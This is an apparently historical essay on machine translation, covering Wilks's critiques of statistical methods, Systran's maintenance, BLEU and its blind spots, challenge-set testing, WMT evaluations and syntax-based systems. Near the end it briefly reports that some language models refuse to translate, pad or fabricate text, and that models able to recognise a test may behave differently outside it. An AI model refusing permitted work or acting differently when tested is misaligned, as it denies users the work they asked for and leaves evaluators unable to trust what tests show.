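Wilks argued that people need access to a program's representations in order to repair it:

1. Any translation program makes errors that someone has to correct.
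2. To correct an error, one must find the part of the program that is responsible and change it.
3. A purely statistical program has no such parts, so "you just provide more data".
4. So a translation program needs rules or other representations that people can get at.

He admitted that the argument was "hard to make precise". One weakness is that it assumes people who can read the rules will know which one to change. Way reports Nagao's remark, based on experience with rule-based systems, that nobody was confident of this. Nagao also favored translating by analogy with stored examples because one can handle a new expression by adding a new pair of translations, which he called "a very simple process". He considered this the better way to improve a program, but Wilks regarded almost exactly the same thing as no repair at all.

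Systran's maintenance shows how repair worked in practice. Systran had about 30,000 lines of program and 6,000 dictionary entries when the European Commission bought it in 1976. Wheeler (1984) reports in *Changes and improvements to the European Commission's Systran MT system 1976/84* that by 1984 it had about 100,000 lines and, for each of three language pairs, about 70,000 single words and 35,000 longer expressions. People had written all of this, but the programs were "opaque to all but the most experienced and dedicated reader". The Commission paid a research group in Cambridge to write another program, Elucid, that annotated Systran's code in plain English.

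Being able to read the entries did not always help a dictionary writer find a mistake. Wheeler describes one puzzling over a translation in which an aircraft "changed its bowl of flight". The French was *assiette de vol*, the attitude of an aircraft, and the entry for it under *assiette* was correct. But a colleague's entry under *manger*, "to eat", made the program translate *assiette* as "bowl" whenever that verb appeared in the same sentence, and in this sentence the pilot was eating his lunch. Both entries were readable and made sense separately, but the dictionary writer could not find the mistake by looking under A.

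The maintainers first solved this with an index of every expression in which a word occurred. Later they used a printout that listed, above each translated sentence, the entries Systran had applied. A refined version also showed the entries Systran had tested and rejected. Wheeler says the printout saved hours of searching. The printout made the output traceable, which the readable dictionary had not done.

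Corrections also interfered with each other. The system would translate *il va de soi* properly as "It goes without saying" one week and as "He is going from itself" the next, because someone had tried out a new idea elsewhere in the program. From the spring of 1981, the Commission therefore kept a fixed version for its translators and a separate one for experiments.

Repair did work with these tools. Between 1980 and 1985, a nuclear research centre in Karlsruhe tracked Systran's progress on two French texts of about 150 sentences each, which it kept secret from the Commission's developers. Pigott reports that errors fell from over 300 to about 45 and the share of comprehensible sentences rose from 75% to 95%. The developers had not seen the texts, so they cannot have simply patched those sentences. But some of the gain must have come from adding vocabulary, which is closer to Nagao's remedy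 than to fixing a rule.

The work was also expensive. By the early 1990s the Commission had about 45 staff and contractors working on Systran. Pigott, who had spent 17 years defending the system, conceded that it was not easy to get a coherent description of how Systran handled any particular feature of language, because the relevant rules were spread over several stages and various kinds of dictionary entry. An evaluation panel recommended rewriting the software in a modern programming language. Experts estimated that this would cost about 6 million ecu, the unit of account that preceded the euro, for the main language pairs, and the Commission decided it could not afford the rewrite.

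So Wilks was right that people could find and change the parts of a rule-based system, but to do so they needed a record of what the program had done with each sentence and a safe place to test their changes. He exaggerated when he said that IBM could only add data, because the group had also added steps that rearranged French and English to make them more alike. Mitchell notes that the group kept such a step only if it improved the system's performance. People can repair a program this way without fully understanding it, but a change can raise average performance without correcting the sentence that prompted it.

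### Reasons for the translator

Wilks suggested that a translator correcting a machine's draft could more easily decide which parts to trust if they could see why the program had made its choices. IBM's program could not show this, so its drafts would be less useful than those of a system that could. He thought this was the only argument against using IBM's output as a first draft, and he immediately added that it was "a moot point" how important such reasons were. He was sharper elsewhere in the talk, saying that because IBM's program had no category for metaphor, with a metaphorical sentence "it either translates or it does not and you cannot ask why".

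Systran's history gives little sign that readable rules made translators more willing to use a program. The printout that listed the dictionary entries was for the people who maintained the system. According to Pigott, five of the six translators whom the Commission first assigned to Systran went back to ordinary work after two months because they saw little future in it. In 1988 the Commission began a trial with two translators from each of six language units, which produced some good results but did not persuade the translators. The centre in Karlsruhe, however, always used Systran's output unedited, for scientists who wanted to follow foreign research. IBM's tool Transman, which offered a draft and a dictionary but no reasons for the draft, made novice translators faster.

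This doesn't settle whether reasons would have helped, because nobody compared translators who were given reasons with translators who weren't. Translators also didn't contribute to the discussion in Montreal. Whitecomb reports that the professionals who had been expected had other priorities, and that those who did attend, mostly students, took no active part.

### The witch-doctor

The fourth argument, also from Wilks, concerned science. He asked the IBM group why their program translated 40–50% of sentences correctly instead of 100%, and suggested two possible answers. The first was that language is redundant. English is about 50% redundant, in that a person guessing a text word by word needs to be told only about half the words. If statistics work by exploiting redundancy, Wilks thought, they should stop working at about that level. The second answer was that there was nothing to explain.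 Wilks said that this would take the group out of rational debate and into "the world of the witch-doctor", who does what he does and notices that it sometimes works.

The first half of this dilemma is weak. Redundancy measures how well one can guess words from other words in the same language, but a translation program can also use the foreign sentence. The percentage of guessable words and the percentage of correct sentences were both about 50, but nothing else connects them.

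The second half is more serious because Wilks added the conjecture that any theory, however bizarre, will translate some sentences. Wilks (1994) repeated the point, noting that even word-for-word substitution works to some degree. If he was right, translating half the sentences correctly is hardly evidence for the theory behind a program. Mercer replied, in effect, that he cared whether something works. The IBM group had a better answer, which no witch-doctor could give. They could prove that their rule for choosing a translation was the right one if the probabilities were accurate, and they could separate search errors from errors in the probabilities. But they could not explain why such crude models of language gave the better translation a higher score as often as they did.

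Wilks later tried to explain this in one of four short essays that Knoblock edited as *Statistical versus knowledge-based machine translation*. Evaluations had shown that translations that read well also tend to be faithful. He suggested that IBM's language model made the output read well, and that faithfulness came with it. This explanation is not very convincing, because a program could ignore the French and print elegant English that was not a faithful translation. In ARPA's tests, Candide had also beaten Systran on fluency but lost to it on adequacy.

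Wilks's argument also seems inconsistent with the start of his talk, where he promised not to use arguments like Noam Chomsky's 1957 criticism that statistical methods failed to explain anything about language. Perhaps he saw a difference between explaining language and explaining a program's results. He was also open about another motive, writing that IBM's work induced "terror" in linguists and AI researchers alike because the rules, word senses and representations to which they had given their careers "may be just fluff". Scholars have good reason to care whether their theories describe anything real, much more reason than someone deciding whether to rely on a translated manual.

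### The box in the pen

Wilks called the last argument the only real issue. It says that without knowledge of meaning, the quality of translation must stop improving at some level:

1. To translate some sentences correctly, one needs facts about the world that the text does not state.
2. Statistics about words do not supply those facts.
3. So a purely statistical program will never translate as well as a person who knows both languages.

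The classic example, already more than thirty years old in 1992, comes from *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960). In a short imagined story, little John looks for his toy box and finally finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing instrument or an enclosure for small children, and many languages have different words for the two. Any reader knows that the enclosure is meant, because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. Nearby words are not a reliable guide to the meaning. A program that chose the writing instrument whenever "inkstand" was near would be right about "the pen in the inkstand" but wrong about "the inkstand in the pen."

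Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" could make the right choice, except by an arbitrary trick that would fail on the next example. His colleagues usually asked why one couldn't give the machine the missing knowledge. He replied that the machine would need a universal encyclopaedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". The number of facts that people know is in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, and so on. Nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine draw such inferences when a person would.

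Bar-Hillel's practical conclusion was milder than his title. He admitted he had no idea how often such sentences occur and supposed they were rare in some scientific texts. But as long as they occurred at all, a translation service that promised human quality would need a person to correct the output. Masterman (1959), whose research group in Cambridge later wrote Elucid, disputed his standard. She argued that "reasonably idiomatic" automatic translation was feasible, and proposed to look for what Bar-Hillel's difficult sentences had in common and address it.

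Bar-Hillel had directed his argument at every kind of program, including rule-based ones. Wilks used it to support one kind, reasoning that if good translation needs knowledge of the world, researchers must find ways to represent that knowledge in the program. His own example was "The soldiers fired at the women and I saw several fall." In Spanish, "several" is *varias* if it refers to the women and *varios* if it refers to the soldiers. People choose the women because they know what happens when someone is shot at. Wilks could not imagine how any serious statistical method would get this right. He also cited a newspaper report about a Spanish priest accused of attacking the Pope, which refers to the priest in five ways. A translator into Spanish has to know that all five refer to him, because it would be odd to call him "the Spaniard" in a Spanish newspaper.

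He also had technical reasons. IBM's language model worked with three words at a time, and he considered four computationally prohibitive. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, there are 8 × 10¹² possible sequences of three words and 1.6 × 10¹⁷ of four, almost none of which will ever appear in any collection of text. IBM also needed parallel corpora, and there were few large ones apart from the Canadian parliament's. Lynette Hirschman of MIT said in Montreal that the cost of obtaining and aligning them was holding back the whole approach.

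But Wilks conceded that any phenomenon will presumably leave statistical traces in a large enough corpus. He denied only that anyone could collect so much text or do the calculations. This makes the second premise a claim about what was practical in 1992, although he said he wanted to fight the point in principle too.

### How the forecasts turned out

The five years in Mercer's prediction ended in 1997. The essays that Knoblock edited date from about a year earlier, when rule-based methods were far from abandoned. Wilks described Systran as still the world's best performer on unseen texts. Eduard Hovy, who worked on another project that ARPA supported, reported that Candide had started out purely statistical and its rival Pangloss purely rule-based, but that both had ended up combining statistics with linguistics. Statistical systems dominated research by the new millennium, several years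 later than Mercer had predicted, and Way wrote in 2009 that the earlier kind of research had largely been abandoned.

Nearly everyone in Montreal expected future systems to combine rules and statistics. Richardson predicted that the rules in existing systems would remain useful, and Hovy expected every serious translation system to be a mixture. Their predictions were accurate for the mid-1990s, but today's leading systems are neural networks that learn from data, without a hand-written grammar at their core. Sergei Nirenburg, another of Knoblock's contributors, thought that fashion in the field changed direction about every thirty years and had last done so around 1990, so rules might be due to return around 2020. By then neural networks had replaced the statistical systems, and the field had moved even further from rules. Nirenburg had recognized this possibility, pointing out that the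 best chess programs contained little knowledge of strategy and still beat the ones that researchers had filled with chess knowledge.

Wilks was right about a ceiling if "pure statistics" means counting sequences of three words, and IBM's borrowing from linguistics is evidence for this. But his forecast failed outright if the term means learning from text without hand-written representations of meaning. Today's language models translate "pen" as a playpen and make "several" agree with "the women". They might have memorised these answers, since both sentences have been in print for decades, but they also handle newly written sentences of the same kind.

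Wilks had joked that if anyone could build a Markov chain 75,000 words long, generating whole novels would be trivial. A Markov chain here is a model that predicts each word from a fixed number of preceding ones. A language model with a fixed limit on how much text it can read is formally a Markov chain, and for many current models the limit is well above 75,000 words. Wilks assumed that the probabilities would have to come from a table of counts, which would be impossible at that length, but a neural network calculates them from its weights.

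He was just as clearly wrong about other tasks. He wrote that "we cannot really imagine" summarising texts or answering questions by purely statistical methods, but language models now do both routinely.

Bar-Hillel's forecast has the opposite fault to Mercer's. He correctly predicted that fully automatic, high-quality translation would not arrive in the foreseeable future, and it took several decades, but he was wrong that no imaginable program could resolve his sentence. A translator, human or machine, may still need something like knowledge of the sizes of boxes and pens, but language models show that people don't have to write this knowledge down, as had been assumed necessary.

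The argument about a ceiling was a prediction about quality, so better translations could refute it. They do not bear on the arguments about repair, reasons and explanation in the same way. When a neural system gets a sentence wrong, its maintainers have no misplaced entry under *manger* to look for, and a translator who doubts a word in its draft still cannot look up why the program produced it. The system's success also does not explain why its method works. Kaplan's answer to Hirst's question holds only for the kinds of text on which somebody has made the comparison.

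## Automatic scores and test sentences

Kaplan had argued that people should judge a translation program by its behaviour, but in the 1990s that meant paying people to read its output. White and Taylor wrote in *A Task-Oriented Evaluation Metric for Machine Translation* (1998) that ARPA's tests had given meaningful results at a high cost. Opinions about a translation vary so much that the organisers needed many raters and translations to even them out. Such tests are too slow for someone who changes a program every day.

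In 2002, Papineni, Roukos and two colleagues at the IBM laboratory that had built Candide proposed an automatic substitute for human judges. Their paper, *BLEU*, describes a score that a computer calculates from how close a machine translation is to a professional human one, assuming that closer translations are better. The name stands for "bilingual evaluation understudy", because the score replaces human judges when developers need quick or frequent evaluations. The researchers believed that many good research ideas were stuck waiting for evaluation.

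### How BLEU works

BLEU counts the word sequences that a translation shares with one or more human reference translations. It starts with single words and calculates what fraction of the words in the translation also occur in a reference. This fraction alone is easy to inflate. Suppose the reference is "The cat is on the mat" and a program outputs the word "the" seven times. All seven words occur in the reference, so the fraction is 7/7. BLEU therefore clips the count, so that a word counts at most as many times as it occurs in any single reference. "The" occurs twice in this reference, which lowers the fraction to 2/7.

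Repeating the calculation for sequences of two, three and four words gives four fractions in all, *p*₁ to *p*₄. Single-word matches mostly reflect whether the translation has the right content, and longer matches reflect whether it reads well. BLEU combines the fractions using their geometric mean, the fourth root of their product, because they shrink quickly as the sequences get longer and an ordinary average would depend mainly on the single words.

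A program could still do well by translating very little. The output "of the" would get perfect fractions if both words stood side by side in the reference. BLEU therefore includes a brevity penalty, BP. If *c* is the total length of the program's translations and *r* that of the references, BP is 1 when *c* is greater than *r*, and e^(1 − *r*/*c*) otherwise. A program whose output is half as long as the references loses almost two thirds of its score. The whole formula is

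BLEU = BP × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

The result lies between 0 and 1, though researchers often multiply it by 100. They add up the matches over a whole test set before calculating the fractions.

To test BLEU, Papineni and colleagues scored English translations of Chinese news stories by three commercial programs and two human translators, one of whom was not a native speaker of either language. The programs scored 0.05, 0.08 and 0.09, and the humans 0.19 and 0.26. Even the better human scored low because two good translators rarely choose the same words. Ten native speakers of English and ten of Chinese then rated a sample of the same translations. The BLEU scores correlated at 0.99 with the English speakers' ratings and 0.96 with the Chinese speakers'. A high correlation is easy to get from five data points when two are for humans who scored far above the machines, but the BLEU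 scores also put the three programs in the same order as the judges did.

Once the reference translations are paid for, scoring another version of a program costs almost nothing. Papineni (2002) called BLEU "cheap, fast, and good". Researchers could try many more ideas. They could also let a computer adjust a system's settings to get the highest BLEU score on a practice set, which would have been impossible with human raters. None of this required anyone to know how the system worked, or even the source language. Systran's maintainers had studied printouts to find out what a change had done, whereas a developer with BLEU could keep a change if the score went up.

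### A better translation with a lower score

Way's example of a missing verb shows what such a developer could overlook. An Arabic sentence without a verb had the reference translation "The two sides highlighted the role of the World Trade Organization". A standard statistical system left out the verb and wrote "The two sides on the role", and a system with a stricter model of English grammar wrote "The two parties reaffirmed the role". Both then continued as the reference did, except that the first system added the abbreviation "(WTO)" at the end. If one leaves out the abbreviation, which has nothing to do with the verb, the counts are:

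| Sequences shared with the reference | "The two sides on the role …" | "The two parties reaffirmed the role …" |
|---|---|---|
| One word | 10 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| Two words | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Three words | 6 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Four words | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| BLEU | 0.70 | 0.63 |

Without the abbreviation, both outputs are as long as the reference, so neither gets a brevity penalty. The grammatical sentence is the better translation, but it scores lower only because it has "parties" where the reference has "sides". BLEU treats "on" and "reaffirmed" alike because neither matches "highlighted".

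Papineni and colleagues knew that BLEU could be wrong about single sentences. A program that writes "East Asian economy" loses points if the references all have "economy of East Asia". They expected such errors to cancel out over a large test, since every system would be affected. This is reasonable if the systems are similar, but one system may differ from the references more often than another for reasons unrelated to quality. Way reports that human judges in a 2007 competition ranked a related Arabic–English system with the stricter grammar first by some margin, although its automatic scores did not reflect the advantage.

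Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, calculated how much bad English BLEU fails to penalise. One of their examples is a machine translation that begins "Appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane". Wherever two neighbouring words do not occur together in any reference translation, one can cut the sentence between them and reorder the pieces without losing a match. This sentence has at least 40,320 arrangements that score as well as the original, and nearly all of them are gibberish. Since "when" and "taken" matched nothing in the references, one could also replace them with "black" and "helicopters" without lowering the score.

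They also tested whether this mattered in practice, with Systran as the rule-based system. They trained a statistical system on the French and English proceedings of the European Parliament, 14 to 15 million words in each language, and tuned it for BLEU, as was usual. They scored both systems on 2,000 sentence pairs held out from the same proceedings. Then they trained weaker statistical systems on parts of the data and picked one, trained on 1/64 of it, whose BLEU score was only slightly higher than Systran's. Three judges rated the fluency and adequacy of each system's translations of 300 French sentences. They rated Systran far higher than its BLEU score implied, which was about level with the weak statistical system or just behind it.

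The choice of text probably explains part of this. Both statistical systems had learned the phrasing of the European Parliament, which the reference translations also used. Systran had not learned it, so it lost points for wording that the judges found good.

The result matters for the older argument because researchers were using BLEU to decide which methods deserved more work. Callison-Burch and colleagues point out that several attempts to add syntax or word senses to statistical systems had failed to raise the score, and suggest that human judges should re-evaluate some of them. Some linguistic methods may have improved translations in ways that BLEU could not detect. But BLEU was not the only reason rule-based systems lost out, because human judges decided the final results of the main annual competition. They also judged the neural systems that came next. In 2016, neural systems entered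 nine of the competition's twelve translation directions, won four and tied for first or second place in the other five.

Callison-Burch and colleagues still recommended BLEU for tracking changes to a single system, comparing systems of the same type, and tuning. They advised against using it to compare systems with very different designs or to detect improvements that affect only a few sentences. Way was harsher, especially about tuning, which he called "a case of the tail wagging the dog". He and a colleague had found that tuning a system for a different measure sometimes produced a higher BLEU score than tuning it for BLEU.

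### Sentences written to be difficult

A score for a whole test set does not show which constructions a system gets wrong, and Way had complained that most statistical researchers couldn't say. One way to find out is to write sentences that each contain a known difficulty and check how the system translates them. Margaret King, who refereed the debate in Montreal, had published a paper on such test suites with Kirsten Falkedal in 1990. White and Taylor planned one for Japanese in 1998. They wanted to find out which errors made a translation useless for each job, from discarding irrelevant documents to publishing, and then to collect a small set of Japanese patterns they could use to predict which jobs a new system was good enough for. They deliberately ignored the causes of errors, which the people classifying the errors did not know and users had little reason to care about.

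Pierre Isabelle, who had co-organised the Montreal conference, returned to the idea when neural systems arrived. For *A Challenge Set Approach to Evaluating Machine Translation*, Isabelle, Cherry and Foster (2017) wrote 108 short English sentences whose closest French translations have a different structure. All but two of the words were common, so that a system would not fail merely because a word was rare in its training data. Each sentence came with a yes-or-no question about one point. For "The repeated calls from his mother should have alerted us", the question was whether the French verb agreed with the plural "calls" rather than the nearer, singular "mother". Three bilingual judges answered the questions for four systems without knowing which system had produced which translation. They ignored all other mistakes, and all three agreed on 89% of the outputs.

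The first two systems were phrase-based statistical systems, which translate groups of words. The second had an additional language model trained on French text. The third was a neural system that the group trained on the same parallel corpus, and the fourth was Google's neural system as of December 2016.

| | Phrase-based | Phrase-based, more French | Neural | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge sentences correct | 31% | 32% | 53% | 68% |
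| BLEU on a standard news test | 34.2 | 36.5 | 36.9 | – |

On the challenge sentences, the additional French text raised the score by one percentage point, and switching to a neural network raised it by another 21. Someone who looked only at BLEU would have thought that the additional text was a large improvement and that the switch hardly mattered.

This contrast probably overstates the neural systems' advantage somewhat, because Isabelle and colleagues chose their examples partly from what they knew about the weaknesses of phrase-based translation. Many of the categories contain only three sentences. The percentages also do not predict how well a system will translate ordinary text, and Isabelle and colleagues say that measuring this still requires tests on randomly chosen text.

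The results for single constructions are more useful. The phrase-based system failed all three sentences in which a noun comes between subject and verb, and both neural systems got all three right. In "The girl whom he was dancing with is rich", "with" has to move to the front of the clause in French (*avec qui*). Google's system did this in all six such sentences and the others in none. But the phrase-based system translated half of the common idioms correctly, compared with a third for Google's system and none for the smaller neural system. Phrase-based systems store whole expressions, which helps with idioms.

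All four systems failed on "John misses Mary". In French the person missed is the subject, so the correct translation is *Mary manque à John*. The subject and object are exchanged in the same way in *Londres plaît à Sam*, for which a 1994 textbook gives a one-line rule. More than twenty years later, Google's system, trained on a vast amount of text, still reversed who misses whom. Today's language models translate such sentences correctly, though nobody wrote the rule for them either.

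Isabelle and colleagues also wrote that it had usually been clear which constructions statistical systems got wrong and why, and that both were harder to determine with neural systems. Eight years earlier, Way had said nearly the opposite about statistical systems. Perhaps researchers had learned a lot about them in the meantime, or perhaps they seemed clear only in comparison with neural systems, which were more obscure.

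Test sentences have to be written separately for each direction of translation, as *A Challenge Set for French → English Machine Translation* (2018) explains. A test into French should include "know", which has two French equivalents, but a test into English doesn't need it. The researchers used the new French sentences to test Google Translate and its competitor DeepL in October 2017 and again in January 2018. A fixed set is convenient for repeated tests because the companies can change their systems at any time.

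### Judging systems that rival human translators

The annual competition is now part of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). Since 2019, it has had a separate task for test suites. Anyone may submit a set of difficult texts, and its designers analyse the results after the competing systems have translated it along with the main test. The title of the organisers' 2024 report states that the era of large language models has arrived but that machine translation is "not solved yet".

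The following year's report, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), compared 60 systems. For most of the languages that people judged, professional annotators marked the errors in each translation and gave it a score. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model, was the best system overall. The human reference translations were rated best, or could not be reliably separated from the best by the judges' scores, for only six of 15 language pairs. Six test suites nevertheless showed that the leading systems had trouble with non-standard spelling and usage, complex sentences, specialist terms and, in some languages, grammatical gender.

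BLEU has largely given way to learned metrics, which are neural networks trained to predict the rating a person would give, and to language models prompted to judge translations. In the same competition, a combination of these ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT first for all but one language pair, but human judges placed it considerably below the best systems. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) had warned of one possible cause. Some systems produce several translations and choose among them using quality estimation, which predicts how good a translation is without a reference. If the metric used to choose resembles the metric used to score, the system gets credit for translations that both metrics overrate. Way's complaint about tuning therefore still applies, even though the metrics are better.

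According to *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (2025), large language models used to score translations did well at ranking whole systems, but older metrics that compare a translation with a reference translation did better on individual passages. Finding the exact errors remained hard for all of them. WMT also tests the metrics on challenge sets, so people now write difficult sentences to test the programs that score translations as well as those that produce them.

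Human judges also have trouble with systems this good. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) re-examined eight systems, seven of which WMT's annotations had left in a single group, and used a finer procedure to sort the eight into seven groups. It also found that machine translations now surpass the human reference in accuracy, and that different ways of judging produce different rankings. For its 2026 competition, WMT (2026) planned to have people compare competing translations of the same text, with all systems included and the weaker ones sampled less and less often.

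A reference translation no longer has the authority it had in 2002. In 2026, WMT used machine translations as references, after people had corrected them or software had selected and reviewed them. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an automatic evaluator whose rankings give one reason to think this is sensible. Translations that people made by correcting a draft had an average rank of 1.3, the best of any entry, while translations that people wrote from scratch averaged 13.3. The paper leaves it to human judges to confirm this result. If they do, people still improve on machine translation, but mostly when they start from a machine's draft.

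### What the test-writers know

Machine Translate's *WMT26*, a programme of the conference held in Budapest in October 2026, lists eight papers on test suites. One tests English sentences whose structure differs from Icelandic, much as Isabelle and colleagues did for French. Others cover legal terms in varieties of German and the tendency to assume that people in certain jobs are men when translating from Turkish, whose pronouns do not mark gender. One of the programme's more than twenty entries is from Apertium, a rule-based system, whose developer made a new language pair by combining dictionaries and translating rules.

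Linguists who would once have recorded in a rule-based system's dictionary that *manquer* exchanges subject and object used that knowledge in 2017 to write a test question. They no longer had a place in building the systems, but they still knew better than anyone where a system was likely to fail, and a BLEU score could not replace that knowledge. Someone deciding whether to rely on a system for legal contracts can learn more from testing it on fifty well-chosen legal sentences than from its average score on news stories.

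It is a smaller job than the rationalists wanted, though. A rule-writer who finds that a program mistranslates "John misses Mary" can add the missing rule. Isabelle and colleagues could only suggest future work on selecting training examples that show the construction or changing the network's design. Test-writers also have to foresee a problem before they can test for it, just as someone had to think of asthma in the pneumonia model. One of the 2026 suites tests whether language models refuse to translate a text, add to it or make things up. Nobody in Montreal had reason to expect a translation program to refuse. A test is also informative only if the program behaves the same way outside it, which was a safe assumption about Google Translate in 2016 but is less safe with AI models that can recognise a test.

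People no longer choose all the difficult test sentences themselves. For part of the 2025 test, Kocmi and colleagues used a neural network that predicts from the source text alone how badly systems will translate it. They kept the documents it rated hardest and checked by hand only that these were not garbled. In 2026, WMT's call for test suites explicitly allowed participants to use language models to write and evaluate them. Such automation makes large tests cheaper, but a predicted difficulty comes without an explanation of what the sentence tests, which a person who chose it could give.

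Well-chosen sentences can also show that a system has not learned the rule it seems to follow. French speakers say *Je me suis brossé les dents*, literally "I brushed myself the teeth". Google's system produced this construction correctly when the subject was in the first or third person but failed when it was "you". A grammar rule for the construction would cover all three persons, so the network had learned something narrower. Finding out what that was would require examining the network itself.

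## Linguistic structure imposed on models and found inside them

Before researchers began looking for rules of grammar in neural networks, they spent years trying to build grammar into statistical systems. Peter Brown of the IBM group had hoped someone would do this, and told Way that translation needed "math and linguistics". Attempts in the 2000s had mixed results. More recently, researchers have found that networks develop some of the structure linguists describe, perhaps including a kind of interlingua, without anyone writing grammar into them. This may mean that linguists described the structure correctly but were mistaken in thinking that people should build it in.

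### Phrases that are not grammatical units

By 2003, statistical systems were moving from single words to phrases. A phrase-based system cuts the source sentence into short sequences of words, looks up a translation for each and puts the results in order. Koehn, Och and Marcu (2003), in *Statistical Phrase-Based Translation*, collected phrase pairs from a parallel corpus in which a program had linked words to their translations. They accepted any two sequences whose words were linked only to each other. Their system beat IBM's Model 4 on all six language pairs they list, raising BLEU from 0.279 to 0.329 for French to English.

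This procedure ignores grammar, so the phrase table contained odd entries such as "house the". To remove such entries, Koehn and colleagues made a version of the system that used parsers on both languages and kept a pair only if each side was a grammatical unit, meaning that one branch of the sentence's parse tree covered exactly those words. Trained on 320,000 German–English sentence pairs, the unrestricted system had 3,152,000 phrase pairs and the restricted one had 373,000, or 12% as many. The restricted system got lower BLEU scores, both with this corpus and with smaller ones.

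The German *es gibt* helps explain why. It literally means "it gives", but the right translation is "there is". In *Es gibt ein Problem* ("There is a problem"), *es* is the subject and *gibt* forms a verb phrase with *ein Problem*, so *es gibt* is not a unit in the tree, and neither is "there is". The restricted system therefore had to discard this pair. Unless it had stored the whole sentence, it had to translate *es* and *gibt* separately, although *gibt* on its own usually means "gives".

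Koehn and colleagues tested whether grammatical phrases were more reliable and the system had done worse only because it had lost so many others. They kept all the phrase pairs and gave extra weight to the grammatical ones, but the scores did not improve significantly. Penalising the grammatical pairs did no significant harm either.

BLEU may have exaggerated the damage from the restriction. Researchers noticed early on that a score based on short word sequences might favour systems that assemble their output from such sequences, as Saphra, Cho and colleagues point out in *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023). But a system that cannot store *es gibt* as a phrase is still limited, whatever its score.

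### A grammar that nobody wrote

A phrase table cannot express a general pattern with a gap in it. Chiang (2005), in *A Hierarchical Phrase-Based Model for Statistical Machine Translation*, had a program learn such patterns by subtraction. Suppose it has stored *es gibt ein Problem* with "there is a problem", and also *ein Problem* with "a problem". It removes the smaller pair from the larger one and leaves a gap on both sides:

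*es gibt* X ↔ there is X

A rule with two gaps can also change the order of phrases. Mandarin puts "with North Korea" before "have diplomatic relations", and the program learned a rule for this:

*yu* X *you* Y ↔ have Y with X

Chiang tested a sentence meaning "Australia is one of the few countries that have diplomatic relations with North Korea". A leading phrase-based system translated it as "Australia is diplomatic relations with North Korea is one of the few countries". Chiang's system got the order right and left out only the word "that".

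These rules look much like the one for *plaire* that a linguist would have written by hand. Chiang's program extracted 24 million of them from a parallel corpus with no nouns or verbs marked, and gave every gap the same label, X. Chiang wrote that the grammar sometimes resembles a syntactician's "but often does not". The grammar raised the BLEU score on Mandarin news from 0.268 to 0.288.

Chiang also saw that his system allowed a fairer test of grammatical units. The pair *es gibt* / "there is" is not a grammatical unit, but *es gibt X* / "there is X" is, since X is a noun phrase and the whole is a sentence. He therefore gave the system a bonus for using stretches of Chinese that a parser recognised as units. The score rose from 0.2877 to 0.2881, which is not a significant difference. The parser was trained on only 250,000 words of hand-analysed Chinese and must have made mistakes, so a perfect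 analysis might have helped more.

### Systems with real syntax

Galley, Graehl and colleagues (2006), in *Scalable Inference and Training of Context-Rich Syntactic Translation Models*, used linguists' categories throughout. Their program learned rules that connect a piece of an English syntax tree with a string of foreign words. One rule matches French *ne*, a verb and *pas* to an English verb phrase made up of "does", "not" and the verb.

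An earlier version had learned only the smallest possible rules, which took too little of the sentence into account. To produce "The gunmen were killed by the police" from Chinese, it used a rule that inserted "were" without requiring a passive marker in the Chinese. A larger rule introduced "were" and "by" together, and only if the marker was present. Larger rules raised BLEU by 3.63 points on a scale of 100. Yet in a 2005 evaluation the syntactic system was 6.4 points behind the group's phrase-based system on both Chinese and Arabic. The comparison was uneven because the syntactic system was unfinished and did not yet use a language model while searching for a translation.

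Two years later, the syntactic system had overtaken the phrase-based one. In *What Can Syntax-based MT Learn from Phrase-based MT?*, DeNeefe, Knight and colleagues (2007) looked for useful phrases that the syntactic system had failed to learn. The phrase-based system had a single entry for "prime minister", which it could use anywhere. The syntactic system had 45 rules, each for a particular kind of noun phrase, and none could produce "current Japanese Prime Minister Shinzo Abe". After DeNeefe and colleagues added larger rules and split the wide branches of the trees into smaller ones, the syntactic system scored 41.3 on Chinese, against 32.8 for the phrase-based system, and 51.8 against 50.5 on Arabic.

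Others also had to alter the trees. Huang and Knight (2006) called the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of hand-parsed English sentences, "imperfect" for translation and gained 2.3 points by relabelling its trees. Wang, May and colleagues (2010), in *Re-structuring, re-labeling, and re-aligning for syntax-based machine translation*, learned better structures and labels with the EM algorithm, which IBM had used to link words. Combined with improved word links, this gained 1.48 points. The linguists' trees were useful, but they worked better once researchers had changed them to suit translation.

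It also matters what these systems had to beat. Zollmann, Venugopal and colleagues (2008), in *A Systematic Comparison of Phrase-Based, Hierarchical and Syntax-Augmented Statistical MT*, noticed that earlier studies had let their phrase-based systems move words only a short distance, four words in Chiang's case and seven in DeNeefe's. When they raised the limit from four words to 12, their own phrase-based system gained 2.6 points on Chinese. That is more than Chiang had gained with his grammar. (Going from seven to 12 was worth only half a point, so the limit does not explain the large lead that DeNeefe and colleagues found on Chinese.) They then compared this stronger system with one like Chiang's and with a third that added labels from English parse trees:

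| BLEU, into English | Phrase-based | Rules with gaps | Gaps and English syntax |
|---|---|---|---|
| From Chinese | 37.0 | 37.8 | 38.1 |
| From Arabic | 53.4 | 53.0 | 53.2 |
| From Urdu | 20.1 | 22.1 | 22.6 |

Structure helped with Chinese and Urdu, which need a lot of reordering, but not with Arabic, which needs much less. Most of the gain came from the rules with gaps, which involve no linguistics, and syntactic labels added half a point at most. Zollmann and colleagues also found that, for one Chinese test set, the phrase-based system could have produced 88% of the translations made by the system with gaps, but it usually gave a higher score to a different translation.

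When Zollmann and colleagues removed the rules with gaps that had occurred fewer than 16 times in the Chinese training data, the advantage over the phrase-based system disappeared. The useful knowledge was spread over a huge number of rare and specific patterns rather than concentrated in a few general rules, about prepositions for instance, which makes it hard for people to write down.

### What neural translation kept

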